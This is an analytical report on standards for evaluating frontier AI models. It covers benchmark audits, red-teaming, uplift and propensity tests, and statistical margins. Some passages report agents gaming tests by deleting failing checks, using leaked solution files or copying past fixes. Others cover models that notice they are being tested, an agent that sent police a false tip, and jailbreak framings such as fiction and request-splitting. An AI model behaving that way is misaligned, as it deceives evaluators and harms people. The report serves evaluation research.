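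Red-teaming allows a closer comparison, because Japan's AI safety institute and the standards bodies both worked on it. The institute published its guide in September 2024. ISO and IEC registered their project seven months later and had published nothing from it by August 2026. Their guidance has to suit more countries and more kinds of AI system, but testers needed advice in the meantime.

EN 18286 looks better if the count starts when the EU published the AI Act, but it still took 24 months, twice as long as the Code.

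Drafting took most of the time for EN 18286. In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC was only about to send the text out for enquiry, and publication followed about nine months later. Skipping the final vote can save only part of those nine months, and CEN-CENELEC may not have skipped it here, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal approval vote on EN 18286 that closed on 11 June 2026.

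Roberts and Ziosi object that even the faster routes at ISO and IEC, such as the Publicly Available Specification, are slow compared with the pace of AI development. They also worry that lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to shape the rules in their own favour.

### The case for taking longer

The standards bodies reply that broad agreement takes time and makes people more willing to accept the result. CEN-CENELEC called its shortcut "exceptional and temporary" and stressed that the enquiry stayed open to all national members and stakeholders. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said these bodies' established procedures give them a strong reputation with governments and industry.

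Formal status also gives a standard an advantage in trade law. A World Trade Organization agreement encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, although it allows broad exceptions. A guideline from a single institute does not have the same standing.

The argument from consensus is weaker if the committees are unrepresentative. One interviewee said that big technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Large companies can also place staff on several national committees and so influence more than one country's vote. Members from the Global South often abstained. Some frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent, so a committee could reach a consensus on testing frontier models without some of the companies that build them.

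In November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

However, a standards body that brings in more of the people it has left out will probably take longer to finish its standards. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Others said that new members sometimes reopened questions the group had nearly settled.

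Consensus has not led many companies to use the international AI standards, either. Interviewees attributed this partly to overlap with documents from institutes and industry groups, which left companies overwhelmed by the choice. Roberts and Ziosi expect companies to use the European standards much more, because they can use them to show compliance with the AI Act. This suggests that legal backing increases adoption more than consensus alone.

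Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the formal bodies should concentrate on well-established problems and leave the newest testing methods to faster organisations. Their evidence concerns bias, where laws and values differ between countries. One interviewee noted that an American rule of thumb for fair selection would be illegal to apply in Britain. Experts may find it easier to agree on whether a model has exploited a software flaw. But testers keep changing how they measure that skill, so a method could be out of date before voting on it ends, even if no country objects.

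## Which kinds of evaluation have an agreed method, and which do not?

Testers agree most about automated evaluations, in which software gives a model questions or tasks and grades the results. Two documents from 2026 explain how to run them, although neither is a formal standard and one is still a draft. Each laboratory largely works out its own method for most other kinds of test, including several of those most relevant to cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

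### What the institutes have said about the gap

The AI safety institutes have been open since 2024 about the lack of agreed methods for some evaluations. That year, the British institute acknowledged that it had no established practice to follow, and NIST doubted that red-teaming protocols were ready for a standard.

NIST had the same difficulty when it began drafting a testing standard. Its *Outline* moves the individual test methods to an appendix because they are so diverse and some are immature. Such a standard could help testers plan, but it would give them much less guidance on how to run a particular test.

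CAISI wrote in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (30 January 2026) that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge". The British institute was still working on the problem that October. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

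The subjects that institutes leave out of their most detailed guides are reasonable evidence of where agreed methods are lacking. Institutes do have some interest in calling their field immature, since their budgets depend on there being work left to do. But they also want other people to adopt their methods, so they would gain little by holding back one that worked.

### Automated evaluations have the most detailed guidance

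An automated evaluation usually uses a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. For multiple-choice questions, a script compares the model's answer with the correct one. For open-ended questions, a second language model often grades the answer against a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain to earn each score.

CAISI's draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers benchmarks of this kind for language models and agents. Its three parts deal with choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers, organisations that use AI and independent evaluators. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by December, and the International Network's July guide still linked to the draft.

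CAISI asked readers which of the practices its draft recommended were already established and which were only emerging. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft classed measuring worst-case behaviour as emerging. That is awkward for frontier safety, because someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it could do for a determined attacker, and its average performance may be a poor guide to that.

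The other document is *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for independent evaluators who use tests that someone else has built. It builds on CAISI's draft and is specific in places, for example about what share of the test items to hold back for the final score. It does not explain how to build a test or interpret the result, so an evaluator who finds that a model scores 40 per cent on a hacking benchmark gets no help in deciding whether that score is a sign of danger.

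The Network also lists questions it could not answer, including whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice and what an evaluator with little money should do first. It has no reliable way to stop a model refusing test items. In the earlier example with 100 planted security flaws, a tester could find the 20 refusals by reading the records, but might not be able to prevent them.

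Automated tests have probably advanced furthest because they are easy to repeat. A second laboratory can download the same items, run the same software and compare scores without recruiting anyone. But the International Network warns that automation can lead testers to focus on whatever a machine can score. Testers can use a script to check whether a piece of attack code worked, but they can't easily use one to check whether a model's plan for disabling a hospital's network would work, though the plan may matter more.

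NIST has since added to this guidance with NIST AI 800-3, a publication on statistical models for benchmark scores, announced in *New Report*. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced another draft, which starts from the observation that requirements and test methods vary greatly between applications. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. If NIST is right, a single standard may have to describe how to design a suitable test and leave much of the content to the people who know the application.

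The Network's guide leaves out six kinds of evaluation: agentic tests, red-teaming, expert assessment, human uplift studies, propensity tests and open-world evaluations. Leaving them out kept the guide short, so their absence does not prove that nobody has a method for them. The guide's references are better evidence of whether a method exists. The Network refers readers to other people's work on agentic tests, human uplift studies and open-world evaluations. For red-teaming, expert assessment and propensity tests, it cites no such work and says only that it may cover the excluded kinds in future publications.

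### Agentic tests: the same score can hide different behaviour

In an agentic test, the model uses tools to work through a task in steps. A tester might build a copy of an airline's booking system in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and ask the model to change a customer's flight. The model looks up the booking, reads the airline's rules and makes the change. A script then checks whether the right flight is in the database.

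An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it, called the harness. One harness might let the agent keep notes during a long task, while another makes it start again when its memory fills up. A standard could require every tester to use the same harness, which would make scores easy to compare but might make a model trained with different tools look weaker than it is. Letting testers choose the best harness for each model brings scores closer to what the models can do, but makes differences between scores harder to explain.

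Agents can also find shortcuts. The International Network mentions agents that look up the answers online, delete a check that their code would have failed, or find a solution file left in the sandbox. Two laboratories could run the same test and get different scores because only one removed the solution file.

Even with identical software, an agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton studied this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and repeated each task five times. They then scored the agents on four aspects of reliability:

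- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing each time
- robustness, or how well it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures do

Two agents can each score 70 per cent on 100 tasks but differ in consistency. One solves the same 70 tasks on every run and always fails the other 30. The other has a 70 per cent chance of solving any given task on each attempt, so over five runs it solves only about 17 tasks all five times (0.7⁵ is about 0.17). A company could keep the consistent agent away from the 30 tasks it can't do, but it would not know which tasks to keep from the erratic one.

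Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. Agents often coped with real technical faults but failed when someone reworded the same request. The study used a limited set of benchmarks, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. They were also urging NIST to include measures like theirs. The case for repeating each task doesn't depend on those measures, though, because a single run cannot distinguish the two agents above.

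In their comment to NIST, the Princeton researchers objected that CAISI's draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. A committee could probably agree on that fairly soon, although five runs cost roughly five times as much as one. Agreeing on how to score the severity of failures would be harder. Most tests count every failure equally, so an agent that deletes a customer database loses as many points as one that returns an answer in the wrong format. Weighting failures by severity would mean deciding how many formatting errors are as bad as one deleted database, and a bank would decide differently from a games company.

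In slides for an April 2026 webinar, NIST (2026) listed its part in standards activities on agents, but it put the measurement and evaluation of agents under research.

### Red-teaming: a failed attack proves little

If a model refuses to give instructions for making a toxin, a red-teamer might present the request as part of a novel, split it into harmless-looking questions, or translate it into a language in which the developer did less safety training. Software can do some of this work, for example by sending thousands of forbidden requests and counting the refusals. The International Network left even automated red-teaming out of its guide.

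A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much harder to interpret. Suppose one laboratory gives two specialists a week with a model, and another runs 1,000 prompts from a public list. Both might report that they found no serious weakness, but the specialists' failure is probably better evidence that the model is hard to break.

Ordinary statistics can't establish that a model will withstand an attacker. If a tester draws 300 prompts at random from a large collection and none gets past the model's safeguards, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts in the collection would. But an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random. He changes his approach after each failure, and he needs only one success.

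CAISI's automatic search for attacks on agents measures the effort needed to break a model. A standard could build on this by having every red team report its effort in the same terms, such as hours of expert time, number of attempts and money spent on computing. Readers could then at least distinguish a week of specialist work from a test that used a list of old prompts.

The teams would also need the same vocabulary, and NIST has made more progress on this. On 9 November 2026, it released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and asked for comments by 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft sorts attacks by criteria such as the stage of a system's life at which they happen, the attacker's goal and how much the attacker knows. With shared terms, laboratories can tell when their tests assumed different attackers, such as an outsider with only a chat window or a thief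 with a copy of the whole model.

Secrecy will remain a problem even if testers agree on vocabulary. A published list of working attacks would help other testers repeat the exercise, but it would also help attackers, and developers could train their models to resist those exact attacks. The ISO and IEC project on red-teaming has to produce guidance that is useful without such a list.

### Expert assessment: the graders may disagree

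Some answers need a specialist to judge them. If a model writes a laboratory protocol for growing a virus, a script can check whether it mentions the right chemicals, but it takes a virologist to tell whether the procedure would work. The International Network defines expert assessment as using specialist knowledge to judge whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level.

Testers can automate part of this work. Experts write a detailed rubric, a language model applies it to thousands of answers, and people check a sample of the grades. The Network accepts this as an automated evaluation and gives advice on it. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of. A model that gives an unusual but workable procedure might get a low score, which would be a serious mistake in a test of dangerous biology.

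Experts who read the answers themselves may notice such a procedure, but they may not agree with one another. Suppose two chemists each accept 80 out of 100 answers and reach the same verdict on 80 of them. If each had accepted 80 answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, both accepting 64 and both rejecting 4. The chemists therefore agreed on 12 more answers than expected by chance, out of a possible 32. This ratio, called Cohen's kappa, is 0.375, which a common rule of thumb classes as only fair agreement.

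A standard could require at least two experts to grade each answer, and require the report to include a figure like this one. Defining who counts as an expert, or how closely the experts must agree before a tester can rely on their grades, would be harder. Few people can judge a virus protocol, and some of those who test such abilities for governments may not be free to discuss their methods.

Grading errors already affect results in much simpler fields. The Princeton researchers found wrong answers in the scoring of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, so an agent that was confident and right could lose points and look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. Customer service has written rules that anyone can check, so a committee should expect more such errors in fields where only a handful of specialists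 know the right answer.

### Human uplift studies: few people, rare successes

A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model, and the other uses what people had before, usually the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Governments worry about whether a model would help a real person make a weapon, and uplift comes closer to measuring that than a benchmark score does.

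In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind, with 153 novices working in a biology laboratory. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the work, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. The result gives no sign that the models helped novices finish.

The result does not support much more than that. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages come to four people in one and five in the other. Even if ten people had succeeded with AI and five without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant on the usual test. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent. That is four times as many people as Hong and colleagues had, and they would all need training, supervision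 and laboratory space.

Researchers could get more information from fewer people by scoring each step of the work separately. But help with single steps may not lead to a finished product, so a standard would have to specify whether to judge a model by the step scores or by the finished product. It would also have to define "novice", because a biology student and an accountant might get very different amounts of help from the same model.

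Another problem is that the comparison group, which has only the internet, may be getting help from AI anyway, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Volunteers also get better at using models during a long study, and developers release new models before researchers finish their analysis. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

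Medical researchers have run randomised trials for decades and have faced some of the same problems, which may be why guidance is arriving sooner here than for some other excluded tests. The International Network recommends existing suggestions from the research organisation RAND, and NIST's November draft is open for comments until 22 February 2027. Well before anyone can afford trials large enough to settle the question, a guideline could specify how to choose volunteers and report the results.

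### Propensity tests: the model may notice the test

A propensity test measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when nobody has told it to. A tester might give an agent a sales target and a customer database it isn't permitted to open, with no sign that anyone is watching. The tester then runs the scenario 1,000 times and counts how often the agent opens the database.

The result depends heavily on the test scenario. With a harder target or a vaguer rule, the same agent might open the database in 5 per cent of runs or in 50 per cent. Testers have no complete list of situations from which to draw a fair sample, and some harmful behaviour is hard to imagine in advance. The Associated Press story *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that an AI agent recently sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A tester listing harmful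 acts could easily have left that one out.

Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, they would do it about 100 times daily.

Another problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model picks up signs that it is in a test, such as customer names that look invented or a situation that is too neat. The International Network warns that such signs, which are unlikely to occur in real use, may change the model's behaviour. This affects capability tests too, but it affects propensity tests more because they are meant to show what a model does when it isn't being tested.

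Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes note there that the task looks like a test. Testers can search for these remarks, often with another language model, and the Network advises them to report any they find next to the score. Suppose an agent leaves the database alone in 990 of 1,000 runs, and in 300 of the 1,000 it writes that this may be a test. The tester can set those 300 aside and look at the other 700, but the agent may have recognised the test in some of those too without writing it down.

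The Network says that measuring such silent recognition is still an open research question. Until testers can measure it, they cannot tell how much of an agent's good behaviour would continue in real use. More realistic scenes may help, but testers have no sure way to check whether they do. Bad behaviour is more informative, because if the agent opens the database in 10 runs, those runs show that it can happen, whatever the agent believed about its situation.

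A standard for propensity tests could require testers to publish their scenarios and report any remarks the model makes about being tested. It could not yet support a statement such as "this model breaks rules in 1 per cent of cases", because nobody knows which cases the figure would cover.

### Open-world evaluations: nobody can run the same test twice

In an open-world evaluation, the system works on a task in the real world, where the tester does not fully control events. For example, an agent might get a real booking site and a real payment card instead of a copy of the site. The International Network calls this an emerging field and refers readers to a 2026 paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

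Such a test avoids some of the artificial signs that reveal a sandbox, but it is hard to repeat. By the time a second laboratory tries the task, the airline may have changed its prices, redesigned its site or blocked the agent. Mistakes also cost real money and can affect people who never agreed to take part. Testers therefore make only a few attempts, too few to give a meaningful percentage, and learn mostly by reading what the agent did.

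Kapoor told the Associated Press in November 2026 that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for something as simple as booking a flight. Older methods look only at whether the agent booked the right flight. An agent could pass that check and still have made a huge mistake on the way, which a tester would discover only by going through all its steps. (Kapoor was also one of the authors of the Princeton study on reliability, so his remark is not independent support for it.)

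Standards writers can't make two open-world tests identical, but they could agree on what to record, such as every action the agent took and every time a person stepped in. They could also agree on limits, such as how much an agent may spend and when someone must stop it. Laboratories could adopt the same record-keeping rules for sandbox tests.

### How ready each kind is for a standard

The table lists the kinds of test roughly in order of how soon a committee could write a usable standard for them, soonest first. The order is a judgement based on how detailed the existing guidance is and how easily a second laboratory could repeat the test.

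| Kind of test | Guidance by December 2026 | Main obstacle | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, with fixed answers | One published guide and one detailed draft | Refusals that testers can't reliably prevent | High |
| Automated, with open-ended answers | The same two documents | The grading model may differ from human judges | Fairly high |
| Agentic | Partial advice in the draft on automated tests | Harness affects the score, and results vary between runs | Medium: repeated runs could come first |
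| Red-teaming | Draft vocabulary; an ISO and IEC project, unpublished in August | Results depend on the attackers' skill and effort | Medium for terms and reporting, low for method |
| Human uplift | A draft open for comment until February 2027 | Large trials are expensive, and models change quickly | Medium for study design, low for firm results |
| Expert assessment | Advice on rubrics, but none on full assessments in the Network's guide | Experts are scarce and may disagree | Low |
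| Propensity | Advice on reporting when a model mentions the test | Models may silently recognise a test | Low |
| Open-world | Early research | Nobody can repeat the same conditions | Low, except for record-keeping |

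## How can a standard ensure that a test measures what it claims?

Automated tests come closest to having an agreed method, but a tester can follow it exactly and still measure the wrong thing. A computer security quiz, for example, may mostly measure how much a model remembers from textbooks. Testers call the capability or tendency they want to measure the "construct", and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures it. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions, and Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate it.

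A standard can require testers to write down how they got from their question to their score, so that others can find the weak step, and to check for the most common mistakes. It can't guarantee either kind of validity.

### From a claim to a score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can help a novice attack a network. The tester should first establish the purpose of the test, which determines what the result has to show. If the developer is deciding whether to add safeguards, it needs to know how much more harm novices could do with the model than without it. A company choosing a model for its own security staff would need a different test.

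Next, the tester has to define the construct, which here is how much the model's help increases the share of novices who break into a network. The tester might define a novice as someone who can use a command line but has never studied security. The network could be 20 office computers with known flaws and nobody watching for intruders. An attack could count as successful if the novice copies a marked file from the server within two days.

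These definitions exclude many cases, such as networks with a security team. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to acknowledge what they have left out and to measure component skills separately. For this claim, the skills include finding a flaw, exploiting it, moving from one computer to the next, and explaining these steps to a beginner.

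The tester then chooses a task. The table compares three candidates.

| Task | What a high score shows | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 500 multiple-choice questions on security | The model knows facts that attackers use | Whether anyone could act on those facts |
| 100 small programs, each with a planted flaw | The model can find and exploit flaws on its own | The novice, and everything after the first break-in |
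| Novices attack a practice network, half of them with the model's help | Novices get further with the model | Defenders, and networks unlike this one |

A tester might pick the planted flaws because a script can score them. A score of 40 would show only that the model, working alone, exploited 40 of 100 flaws in small programs. To support the claim about novices, the tester must also assume that a model able to exploit a flaw can talk a beginner through doing it, and that the small programs resemble the software on an office network. Either assumption could be wrong.

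A low score could also mislead, because a model that exploits none of the flaws might still help a novice by explaining how to use someone else's hacking tool. A low score is reassuring only if the attack is impossible without the skill that the test measures.

In its draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, CAISI asks evaluators to record how they will use the result and which construct they are measuring (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). They should also document whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or is only a proxy. If it is a proxy, the International Network advises them to gather evidence that it is connected to the construct, drawing on experts, likely uses and threat models, which describe who might attack and how.

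A tester who followed this advice could still use the planted flaws but would have to call them a proxy. Smith also reports that CAISI considers automated benchmarks less effective when people take part in the task. To support a claim about novices, the tester needs an uplift study. Few testers can afford a large one, so many will rely on proxies for now.

### Choosing a benchmark

One way to check a proxy is to compare it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two ideas from the social sciences. Tests of the same construct should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should agree less closely (discriminant validity).

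A tester might run 20 models on three hacking tests and one mathematics test. If the hacking scores correlate at 0.9 with one another but only at 0.4 with the mathematics scores, the hacking tests probably measure something specific to hacking. If all four correlate at 0.9, they may mostly measure each model's general capability. But high correlations among the hacking tests wouldn't show that they measure whether a model can carry out an attack, because three quizzes about hacking could also correlate closely.

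The benchmark also has to be the right difficulty. The International Network tells evaluators of frontier models to watch for saturation, which happens when the best models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. If a benchmark is so hard that every model scores zero, the tester can't see that one of them is getting close to a dangerous ability.

A score of 10 per cent could be poor, or it could be better than most professionals manage. The Network therefore recommends statistically robust baselines, such as human performance. If two out of five security professionals solve a task, the baseline is 40 per cent, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 85 per cent. For the claim about novices, the right baseline is the performance of novices who have only the internet.

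Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers, so the model can score well from memory. To reduce this risk, the Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. NIST announced a programme in 2026 that does this by testing models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind*. CAISI also warns about giving models internet access during a test.

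Testers who check a sample of an automated grader's decisions, as the Network advises, can also use it to correct the score. For example, a language model might grade 1,000 answers and accept 600. Experts then regrade 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random, of which the model had accepted 60. If the experts reject 12 of those 60 and accept 3 of the other 40, they have accepted 51 in total. The model's score on the sample was 9 points too high, so the best estimate for the whole test falls from 60 to 51 per cent.

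The Network mentions prediction-powered inference, which makes this correction and calculates its uncertainty. In the example, the margin of error would be about 8 points, compared with about 10 with only the 100 expert grades. The automated grades help, but much less than 1,000 expert grades would.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, found such checks useful when it applied CAISI's draft to language models that recommend homes to buyers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that the group's staff audited the raw data by hand and found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The letter doesn't give the number of errors, so it can't be used to estimate how often automated scoring misses them.

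### What audits of three benchmarks found

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from a real bug that someone fixed in one of 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own fix. The model's fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

OpenAI's staff audited 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 per cent had serious faults, which comes to 82 problems:

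- In 49, the hidden tests insisted on details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem required a function with a particular name, which the description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. One described a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The other 7 had various faults.

The 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Readers would have thought that the best model failed almost one problem in five because of its own limits, when it might have had very little left to solve. There are probably more faults, because the engineers only looked at problems that o3 tended to fail, and so would have missed problems where the tests accept a wrong fix.

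OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the software's release notes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one problem and its exact fix when given only the problem's ID.

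Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a few points. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many such tests, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27 per cent of the benchmark. Human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken, or 34 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

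The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The higher score equals about 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of faults only 531 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. In other cases, models may have cheated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

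OpenAI builds models that these benchmarks rank, so it has a reason to look hardest for faults that lower its scores. But its audits also found faults that raised scores, including signs that its own model had seen the answers. Such faults matter for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI uses similar evaluations when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

FrontierMath had even more errors, although expert mathematicians wrote and checked its problems. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The figure had risen to 42 per cent by 12 June, when Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

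Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version produced higher scores across the board but similar rankings. The old version could therefore have been relied on to show which model was best, but anyone who had promised to act when a model reached a certain score might have acted too late. The correction also showed how close the benchmark was to saturation. The best model now scored 88 per cent on the hardest problems, which left only about five of them to distinguish it from a better model.

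The International Network's advice on such errors is to inspect test items by hand where possible. That would not have protected people who used SWE-bench Verified, because three experts had already reviewed every problem before its release. OpenAI found the faults by going back to problems that a strong model kept failing. For benchmarks that inform safety decisions, a standard could require the people who maintain them to:

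- review the items that the best models keep failing
- review a random sample of the items that models pass
- test whether models can recite the questions or answers
- publish the number of known faults with each version

Paying six engineers to review a task is expensive, and AI agents can now do some of the searching for flaws. But agents should not make the final decision, because OpenAI's human reviewers found about a quarter more broken tasks than its agents did.

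### These questions, or questions like these?

Even when every question is sound, a score depends partly on luck. The model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and the benchmark may happen to contain questions that suit it. NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), deals with both problems. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions.

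In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions, a model has a 0.9 probability of correctly answering each question in one half and a 0.3 probability for each question in the other half. Its expected score is 60 per cent.

To find the margin of error, the tester first works out how much results vary from run to run. If the model has probability p of getting a question right, the variance of one attempt is p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for the easier questions, 0.21 for the harder ones, and 0.15 on average. The questions also vary in difficulty. Their probabilities are 0.3 above or below the average of 0.6, so the variance between questions is 0.3², or 0.09.

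Benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed, so only the variation between runs counts. With one run per question, the variance of the score is 0.15/200, or 0.00075. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.027, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of 5.4 points either way.

To estimate generalised accuracy, the tester has to include both kinds of variation, because another set of 200 questions might have been easier or harder. The variance is (0.15 + 0.09)/200, or 0.0012, which gives a margin of error of 6.8 percentage points.

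If the model answers each question ten times, the variation between runs falls from 0.15 to 0.015, and the margin for benchmark accuracy falls to 1.7 points. Repeating the questions doesn't reduce the variation between questions, which stays at 0.09. The variance for generalised accuracy is therefore (0.015 + 0.09)/200, and its margin falls only to 4.5 points.

| Questions | Runs of each | Total answers | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
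|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 5.4 points | 6.8 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.7 points | 4.5 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 4.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.7 points | 2.1 points |

With unlimited runs, the tester would know exactly how well the model does on these 200 questions, but would still be unsure by 4.2 points how well it does on similar ones. The 2,000 answers would be better spread over 2,000 different questions, if someone could write that many good ones.

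Repeated runs still help to check how consistent the model is, but the tester also needs the right formula for the margin. Many evaluators use a formula that divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST points out that this gives a margin that is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example, a tester with one run per question would report a margin of 6.8 points for both, but the correct margin for benchmark accuracy is 5.4.

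The choice of margin can change a decision. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model can solve 63 per cent of tasks of a certain kind, and the model scores 60 per cent with ten runs. Because the promise covers tasks of that kind in general, not just those in the test, the right margin is 4.5 points, and the model may already have reached 63 per cent. Using a margin of 1.7 points would make the model look safely below that level.

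CAISI's draft on automated tests also names both sources of variation, according to Princeton University's comment on the draft. A standard could therefore require every report to state which type of accuracy it gives, how many questions and runs it used, and the resulting margin of error.

### What a generalised linear mixed model adds

The calculation above treats each model separately. Keller and colleagues also use a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The technique treats the questions' difficulties as a sample from a larger population, so the tester can draw conclusions about other questions of the same kind.

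In the example, the odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 on the easier questions and 3 to 7 on the harder ones. If a better model doubled the odds on every question, the probability of a correct answer would rise from 0.9 to about 0.95 on the easier questions and from 0.3 to about 0.46 on the harder ones. The same gain in ability would add about 5 percentage points on the easier half of the test and 16 on the harder half, and a tester who saw only the average scores would miss this difference.

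Keller and colleagues tried the technique on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from the simpler methods, usually with narrower margins of error. It also separated the variation between questions from the variation between runs. A group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on each of two sets of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. But the models were more consistent from run to run on the table questions than on the fallacy questions, and their success depended more on which question they got.

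The estimates of difficulty can also help auditors find faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. A question that nearly every model fails may be very hard, or its answer key may be wrong, so auditors could start with those questions.

The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions. A common one is that question difficulty follows a bell curve, with most questions near the middle. The example doesn't fit this assumption because its questions fall into two separate groups. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data, and a standard that allowed the technique should require them to run those checks and report the results.

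Neither calculation corrects for a bad benchmark. If 16 per cent of the tasks reject correct answers, more runs will make the score more precise but still wrong. A margin of error for "questions like these" is useful only if the tester can say which questions count as similar.

### Does a good score predict real harm?

Even a test with sound questions and correct margins may predict little about what happens after release. NIST lists as an open question how well pre-release evaluations predict a model's later risks and effects. The Princeton researchers mention a growing number of field reports in which AI agents did worse in real use than on benchmarks. In a related criticism of CAISI's draft, the NFHA says that the most important decisions come at the beginning, when testers decide what to measure, and that careful work afterwards can't make up for leaving out the harm that matters. The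 NFHA wants tests for discrimination in particular, but the argument applies just as well to cyber-attacks.

Benchmarks are still useful because they are cheap to run, and a developer can treat a sudden jump in scores as a sign that it needs to run a more expensive test. But a standard should require more evidence before anyone uses a score to claim that a model is, or isn't, dangerous in the real world.

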